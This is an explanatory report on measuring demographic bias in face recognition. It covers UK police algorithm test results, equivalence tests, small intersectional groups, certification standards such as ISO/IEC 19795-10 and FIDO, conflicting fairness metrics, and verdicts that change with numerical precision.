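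Even a tiny false positive rate could matter in the real database, which is about 100 times as large as the test database. According to the laboratory's report on Corsight, the rate grows in proportion to the number of photographs as long as it stays small. Idemia's rate fell from 10% to 1% between thresholds of 1860 and 2343. If it kept falling at that pace, it would be about 0.004% at 3500, the laboratory's example threshold. In a database 100 times as large, that would be about 0.4%, or one in 250 searches for people who are not in it. This is a rough extrapolation from a test with good photographs and equal groups in the database. It doesn't give a rate for Black women.

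### How an equivalence test would work

An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no gap, and a lack of evidence leaves that assumption in place. An equivalence test instead assumes that the gap is at least as large as some limit, so concluding that it is smaller requires evidence.

The evaluator first chooses *d*, the largest gap that would be acceptable in practice. One test then checks whether the data rule out a gap of *d* or more in one direction, and another checks the opposite direction. The evaluator can declare equivalence only if both tests succeed. If each uses a 5% significance level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −*d* and *d*. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

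The table applies this to the gap between Black women and Black men. It uses Newcombe's method for results with no errors because the simple interval would have zero width.

| Algorithm and threshold | Observed gap | 90% interval | Smallest limit it could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.8 | 9.5 points | 5.2 to 13.8 | about 14 points |
| Idemia, 2010 | 5.5 | 1.3 to 9.7 | about 10 |
| Idemia, 3500, each search counted | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | about 0.5 |
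| Idemia, 3500, each person counted once | 0 | −5.0 to 4.3 | about 5 |

With a limit of one point, whether Idemia's best setting passes depends on how strongly searches for the same person are related, which an evaluator can't estimate from a test with no errors. The last column shows what each result could support. The evaluator must still choose the limit before seeing the data, because almost any system could pass if the limit were chosen afterwards.

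A small sample makes an equivalence test harder to pass, which gives a company or a government a reason to test more people. If both groups have the same true rate *p*, the number of independent people needed in each group for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

For a rate of 1% and a gap limit of one percentage point, this gives about 1,700 people per group. The laboratory had 60 Black women and 51 Black men. An evaluator can instead set a ceiling for each group's rate. To show with 95% confidence that a group's false positive rate is below one in 1,000, the evaluator needs about 3,000 independent searches with no false matches, around five times as many searches as the laboratory ran for Black women.

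In a large sample, a gap can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. For example, a gap of 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.1 has a 90% interval from about 0.1 to 0.5, which is within a limit of one point.

### What the police and the government did

Police chiefs had known about the problem for more than a year before the results came out. According to Wilding and Boffey, they learned in September 2024 that false matches were more likely for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting too few leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%.

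That drop is far larger than the test results would lead us to expect. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 loses only about 7% of the true matches. Either most of the potential matches that police lost were false, or pictures from police searches score so much lower than the test photographs that the higher threshold removed many correct matches. The first explanation would weaken the case for returning to the lower threshold and the second would strengthen it, but the published figures don't show which is right.

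In a statement quoted by DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database defended the reversal as a way "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm" and said the council had reissued its training and guidance. The Home Office also relies on human checks. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and police must seek other evidence before acting on it. The laboratory did not test whether these checks catch false matches or work equally well for every group. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

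The deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, called it "disappointing" that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said that meaningful oversight depends on the timely publication of such research.

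In fairness to Cognitec, the software tested was old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has since reached version 5.9. The laboratory's results therefore describe the version police were using, not the one Cognitec now sells.

### Developments in 2026

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police had paused live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO's audits of five forces' use of face recognition led to 107 recommendations, which the forces accepted in full or in part. The audits covered checks for accuracy and bias, among other areas.

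The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, summarizes the findings from November. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches, and that records of searches were incomplete. The 74% includes correct matches, so it isn't a false positive rate. The incomplete records make it harder to find out how often the human checks fail.

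Also in November, the government announced a new legal framework. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says police technologies will have to undergo rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender or race. It describes the new search algorithm, which forces can start using in 2027, as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

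In its summary eleven months earlier, the Home Office had claimed only that the algorithm could be used at settings with no significant variation. The laboratory's test supports that narrower claim. The announcement mentions no larger study. It also doesn't specify a minimum number of people for the required bias tests or the largest gap a system may have and still pass.

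## How should gaps for small groups be reported and acted on?

The police test included only 60 Black women, and many intersectional groups in other tests are much smaller. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that small groups make the usual definitions of fairness meaningless. A typical definition calls a system fair if its performance for every group is within a small distance of its overall performance. Accuracy for a group of one person is either 0% or 100%, so if overall accuracy is 90% and the limit is five points, the system fails whether it gets that person right or wrong. Such tiny groups are hard to avoid because, even without age, three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities make 2,592 combinations.

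A rule that counts only statistically significant gaps leaves the smallest groups with almost no protection, because gaps for small groups rarely reach significance.

Himmelreich and colleagues describe two tests that put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Both compare a minimum accuracy with an interval of 1.64 standard errors on either side of each group's result. The "optimist" presumes the system is fair and rejects it only if some group's whole interval is below the minimum. The "pessimist" presumes the system is unfair and accepts it only if every group's whole interval is above the minimum.

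Suppose the minimum accuracy is 80% and the system is right on six of the ten people in a group. The interval runs from about 35% to 85%, so the optimist accepts the system and the pessimist rejects it. If the system is right on 60 people out of 100, the interval runs from 52% to 68% and both reject it. The pessimist can also reject a good system for lack of data. A system with a measured accuracy of 90% needs a group of about 25 people to pass the pessimist's test.

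The optimist's test gives a company a reason to test few people. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that the optimist's score tended to rise with more data on common benchmark datasets. But they also trained the models on the additional data, which usually makes a model better. An outside auditor who tests more people doesn't improve the system, so the experiment doesn't show whether more testing alone would raise the score.

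The pessimist's test has a flaw too, because it uses the Wald interval. If a group has only one example and the system gets it right, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, and the group passes. The lower limit of a Wilson interval would be 27%.

Both tests also require sufficiency, meaning that every group has enough accuracy, rather than equality between groups. If the minimum is 90%, a system passes when its accuracy is known to be 99% for one group and 91% for another. An evaluator who also cares about the eight-point gap has to set a separate limit for it.

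### Why weighting by group size favors large groups

The definition from Kearns and colleagues multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population and compares the result with a limit. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never violate it, even if the system gets every member wrong. In the police study, Black women were about 1% of the people arrested and White men 69%, so the same limit would allow a gap of up to about 100 percentage points for Black women but only 1.4 points for White men.

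The weighting can also discourage data collection. In an example from Himmelreich and colleagues, a system is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which is within the limit. If the evaluator recruits more people from the group until they make up 20% of the data, and the overall accuracy stays the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 and the system fails, although it is no worse than before. (The paper prints 0.014, a misplaced decimal point.) Weighting by the group's share of the real population would remove this incentive, but small minorities would still have less protection.

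Multiplying a group's gap in error rate by the group's size makes sense for measuring total harm, because the result is the number of extra errors as a share of everyone. But it is a poor way to judge whether the system works for members of a particular group. A confidence interval can show how uncertain a small group's error rate is without making a larger gap acceptable for that group.

### How much evidence is enough to act?

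The answer depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a failure is real, *F* the cost of acting if it is not, and *M* the cost of not acting if it is. Acting has the lower expected cost if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a benefits agency checks claimants' identities with face verification software that wrongly rejects 5% of people overall. In a test, it wrongly rejects four of 30 older darker-skinned women. The agency estimates that ignoring a real failure would cost these women $500,000 in delayed payments. This figure and the other costs in the example are invented.

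| Action | Cost if there is no failure | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate by testing 200 more women | $20,000 | 4% |
| Pause the software for this group and have staff check identities | $300,000 | 38% |
| Publicly accuse the supplier | $10 million | 95% |

If the true rate were 5%, the chance of four or more rejections out of 30 would be about 6%, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. But suppose experience with similar products suggests a 20% chance that the true rate for this group is 15% and an 80% chance that it is 5%. Four rejections out of 30 are about 4.5 times as likely at 15% as at 5%, so the result raises the probability that the true rate is 15% from 20% to 53%. The agency should therefore investigate and pause the software, but not accuse the supplier.

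If the software then rejects 26 of the 200 additional women, the probability exceeds 99.9%. On these figures, that is enough to justify an accusation, provided the agency has also ruled out wrong labels, unusual photographs and other explanations. The calculation considers only two possible rates, and a different starting probability would change the first result considerably.

The amount of evidence required also depends on whose losses the evaluator counts. A false accusation harms the supplier, while a missed failure harms the claimants, so a supplier that considers only its own losses will demand far more evidence before it acts.

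### From an exploratory finding to new data

Barocas and colleagues compare a confirmatory evaluation to a scientific experiment. The evaluator states the hypotheses in advance and accounts for every other factor that could affect performance. In an exploratory evaluation, evaluators can search many groups and change the design as they go, but the results are not conclusive. They mainly show which groups should get a confirmatory test.

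The second test needs data suited to its question. Barocas and colleagues describe four sources: existing datasets, images from the web, data from the system's own users, and new data collected directly from people. Most existing datasets have too few people from rare groups or no labels for factors such as lighting, and web images usually have similar problems. Data from the system's users reflect real conditions but may include few people from a small group. The evaluator will therefore often have to recruit people from that group directly.

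Barocas and colleagues also compare three ways to handle factors such as lighting and glasses. The evaluator can reproduce the mix of conditions found in real use, but then one of these factors may explain a gap between groups. For example, NIST found a higher false negative rate for Asian people in its 2019 study but noted that more time may have passed between their photographs. Holding a factor constant avoids this problem but can hide failures. Poor light affects face detection more for darker skin, so a test in good light would miss part of the gap. The most conclusive approach is to test every group under the same mix of varied conditions. This takes more data, which is another reason to limit a confirmatory test to a few groups.

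### A report on eight groups

The following invented report covers face verification software that compares a selfie with an identity document. An error means the software failed to recognize the right person. Each of the 2,990 participants stated their age and gender, had their skin tone measured, and took four selfies.

Before the test, the evaluator published the list of groups, the software's matching threshold, and the reference group, lighter-skinned men under 60. The plan set the largest acceptable gap at five percentage points and specified a Bonferroni correction for seven comparisons. Errors on two selfies of the same person had a correlation of about one-third, so the effective sample size was half the number of images.

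The report uses three verdicts:

- **Gap shown to be small:** the corrected interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.
- **Gap shown:** the interval excludes zero but extends beyond five points.
- **Undetermined:** the interval includes zero and extends beyond five points.

The rates have ordinary 95% Wilson intervals. The gaps are in percentage points and have corrected Newcombe intervals, at a confidence level of 99.3%.

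| Group | People (images) | Errors | Raw error rate | Modelled rate | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter men under 60 | 1,000 (4,000) | 80 | 2.0% (1.5 to 2.7) | 2.0% | reference | |
| Lighter women under 60 | 900 (3,600) | 90 | 2.5% (1.9 to 3.3) | 2.5% | 0.5 (−0.8 to 1.9) | gap shown to be small |
| Darker men under 60 | 400 (1,600) | 48 | 3.0% (2.0 to 4.4) | 3.0% | 1.0 (−0.6 to 3.2) | gap shown to be small |
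| Darker women under 60 | 300 (1,200) | 108 | 9.0% (7.0 to 11.6) | 8.6% | 7.0 (4.1 to 10.7) | gap shown |
| Lighter men 60 and over | 200 (800) | 24 | 3.0% (1.7 to 5.2) | 3.0% | 1.0 (−0.9 to 4.3) | gap shown to be small |
| Lighter women 60 and over | 150 (600) | 24 | 4.0% (2.3 to 6.9) | 3.9% | 2.0 (−0.4 to 6.3) | undetermined |
| Darker men 60 and over | 30 (120) | 6 | 5.0% (1.7 to 13.7) | 4.2% | 3.0 (−0.9 to 16.5) | undetermined |
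| Darker women 60 and over | 10 (40) | 4 | 10.0% (2.8 to 30.1) | 5.2% | 8.0 (−0.2 to 37.4) | undetermined |

The modelled rates come from simple shrinkage towards the overall error rate of 3.2%. For the ten older women with darker skin, the overall rate has 71% of the weight, so the modelled 5.2% is weak evidence about this group. The verdicts therefore use only the raw results.

The verdict for older darker women is undetermined, although their observed gap is the largest. A significance test would put them in the same category as lighter women under 60, whose gap is almost certainly below two points. Without the correction for multiple comparisons, the interval for older darker women would start at 0.8 points, and the verdict would be "gap shown". Publishing results for all eight groups lets readers see how many comparisons the evaluator made and apply a different correction.

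The table shows a gap for darker women under 60, but the gap may be within the five-point limit because its interval starts at 4.1 points. Anyone claiming that the software breaks the limit would need more data, but the evidence is already strong enough for the developer to start looking for the cause.

The evaluator should also report how many people account for the errors. The four errors among older darker women could come from one person or from as many as four. The average correlation from the whole test may not apply to a group this small.

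For older darker women, the gap is still undetermined, and the next step is a confirmatory test of this one comparison. If their true error rate is 10%, about 110 independent observations would give a more than 80% chance of confirming the gap. That is 55 new people with four selfies each, if the correlation stays the same. If their true rate is 2%, like the reference group's, the same test would have about an 80% chance of showing that the gap is smaller than five percentage points.

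### What a current toolbox calculates

No widely used tool produces all of this report automatically, but meval, the medical imaging toolbox from Sutariya and Petersen, calculates much of it. It provides Wilson intervals for simple rates. It also provides intervals for the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. It normally calculates these with DeLong's method, which works badly for small groups, so it switches to a version of Newcombe's method when a group has 50 or fewer samples or the model separates the two kinds of patients perfectly. It uses bootstrap intervals for other measures.

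In meval, the user chooses a minimum group size and the largest number of attributes to combine. meval then compares each group with people who differ from it on every one of its attributes. For example, it compares women under 25 with people who are not women and are at least 25. With 30 groups, this takes 30 tests instead of the 435 needed to compare every pair, and meval applies Holm's correction to the 30 tests. But the comparison leaves out young men and older women, so a significant gap could come from age, gender or their combination.

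By default, the toolbox's charts show the groups that rank highest by both gap size and p-value. This is useful for finding faults, but the gaps shown are likely to look larger than they are. The toolbox also returns the full results, which the evaluator should publish. The charts mark other gaps as "not significant", so the user has to add an equivalence limit to tell small gaps from undetermined ones.

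### What standards and certification require

The standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024), sets rules for measuring demographic differences in biometric recognition. Before the evaluation, the tester must write a plan that specifies the groups, the performance measures, the size of difference that matters, the required sample size, and target rates for type I errors (false alarms) and type II errors (missed differences). Testers should also state the expected uncertainty and the statistical tests they will use. They should not infer a person's group from the image used to test the system, because a distorted image could affect both the group label and the test result.

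The standard explicitly allows groups that combine attributes, such as gender and ethnicity, but leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable. It doesn't cover software that estimates gender or age, so an audit like Gender Shades would fall outside it. ISO lists the standard as due for revision.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, has turned the standard into a pass-or-fail test. Its face verification program, described in its *Bias in Biometrics*, tests at least 50 people in each group and uses a 95% confidence interval to compare the group's false reject rate with a 6% benchmark. FIDO chose this benchmark to keep the chance of wrongly finding a difference below 5%. The program tests skin tone, age and gender separately, so a failure limited to older darker-skinned women could go unnoticed.

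This rule gives the supplier the benefit of the doubt. Suppose a group fails only if its whole interval is above 6%, and each of its 50 members makes one attempt. The group would fail only if the software rejected at least seven members, or 14%. If the true rejection rate were 12%, twice the benchmark, the group would still pass about 61% of the time. The opposite rule, which passes a group only if its whole interval is below 6%, would not work with 50 people, because the upper Wilson limit is 7.1% even with no rejections.

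The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) put the burden on the supplier for the overall false reject rate by calling for the upper end of an 80% interval to be below 7%, or 5% at stricter levels. The Alliance notes that suppliers usually aim for much lower rates so that an unlucky sample doesn't make them fail. A similar rule for each group would give suppliers a reason to pay for larger samples, though it would make certification more expensive.

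### When fairness metrics disagree

A system can also pass one measure of fairness and fail another, even with unlimited data. Suppose two face recognition systems have these false match rates per 100,000 comparisons for four groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Largest difference | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| System B | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

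System A is fairer if we measure the gap between groups as a difference, but System B is fairer if we measure it as a ratio. System A makes fewer errors for every group, so a buyer who looked only at the ratio would choose the system that is worse for every group.

ISO's standard includes both measures. For more than two groups, it adds the ratio of the highest error rate to the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Both of these additional measures would favor System B here, because they depend on relative differences. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that the standard calls for differences and ratios by group but doesn't prescribe a single fairness score.

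The gaps a report shows also depend on the threshold. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows the standard's recommendation to use one threshold for every group. It strongly discourages the older practice of choosing the best threshold for each group, which makes a system look fairer than it would be in use. In Sutariya and Petersen's chest X-ray test, the model used a shared threshold and wrongly labeled patients with abnormal X-rays "No finding" at significantly different rates across racial groups, but the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, did not differ significantly.

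In 2026, researchers at Fime, a company that tests and certifies technology, worked with academic partners to compare 19 fairness metrics in *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*. They concluded that the right metric depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026) concludes in *Certifying fairness in face recognition* that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. Because a supplier could run all 19 metrics and publish the most flattering result, a certifier should choose the metrics before the test and explain which harm each one measures.

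*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) is much weaker evidence. It reports high disagreement between metrics for two face recognition models, but it sorts people into four groups by the first letter of their names. In the published example, accuracy, false positives and false negatives all rank the groups in the same order, yet the study's disagreement index comes to about 0.9 for these figures, close to the 0.99 to 1.14 that Alsayed reports as substantial disagreement. The formula doesn't account for high accuracy being good and high error rates being bad, so it counts agreement between them as disagreement.

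### Verdicts that change with numerical settings

A pass-or-fail verdict can change even when the model, the people and the metric stay the same. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran fixed models with different numerical settings, such as less precise arithmetic, which makes a model cheaper to run. The study tested language models and models for tabular data, not vision systems, on tasks that included predicting income and hospital readmission.

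In the main analysis, the settings that companies commonly use to save computing power changed six of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval contained the pass mark and none of the other 43. Zhang and Chu made this split after seeing the results, but they fixed the rule in advance for a second language model and found a similar pattern. There, the settings changed two of the five verdicts near the pass mark and none of the other 15.

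In one case, a language model predicted employment for men and women at rates 5.7 percentage points apart, so it failed a test with a limit of five points. At lower numerical precision, the gap fell to 4.2 points and the model passed. But it also predicted that 54% of people were employed instead of 45%, and it failed again when Zhang and Chu adjusted the threshold to select the same number as before. More limited changes to the arithmetic, which left the stored weights untouched, didn't change any pass or fail results in the planned tests.

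Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors declare the groups, tests and acceptable numerical settings before calculating any results. They should then report whether the verdict changes across those settings, separately from sampling uncertainty. If the same pattern holds for vision systems, the verdicts most likely to change would be those a confidence interval already shows to be undetermined.
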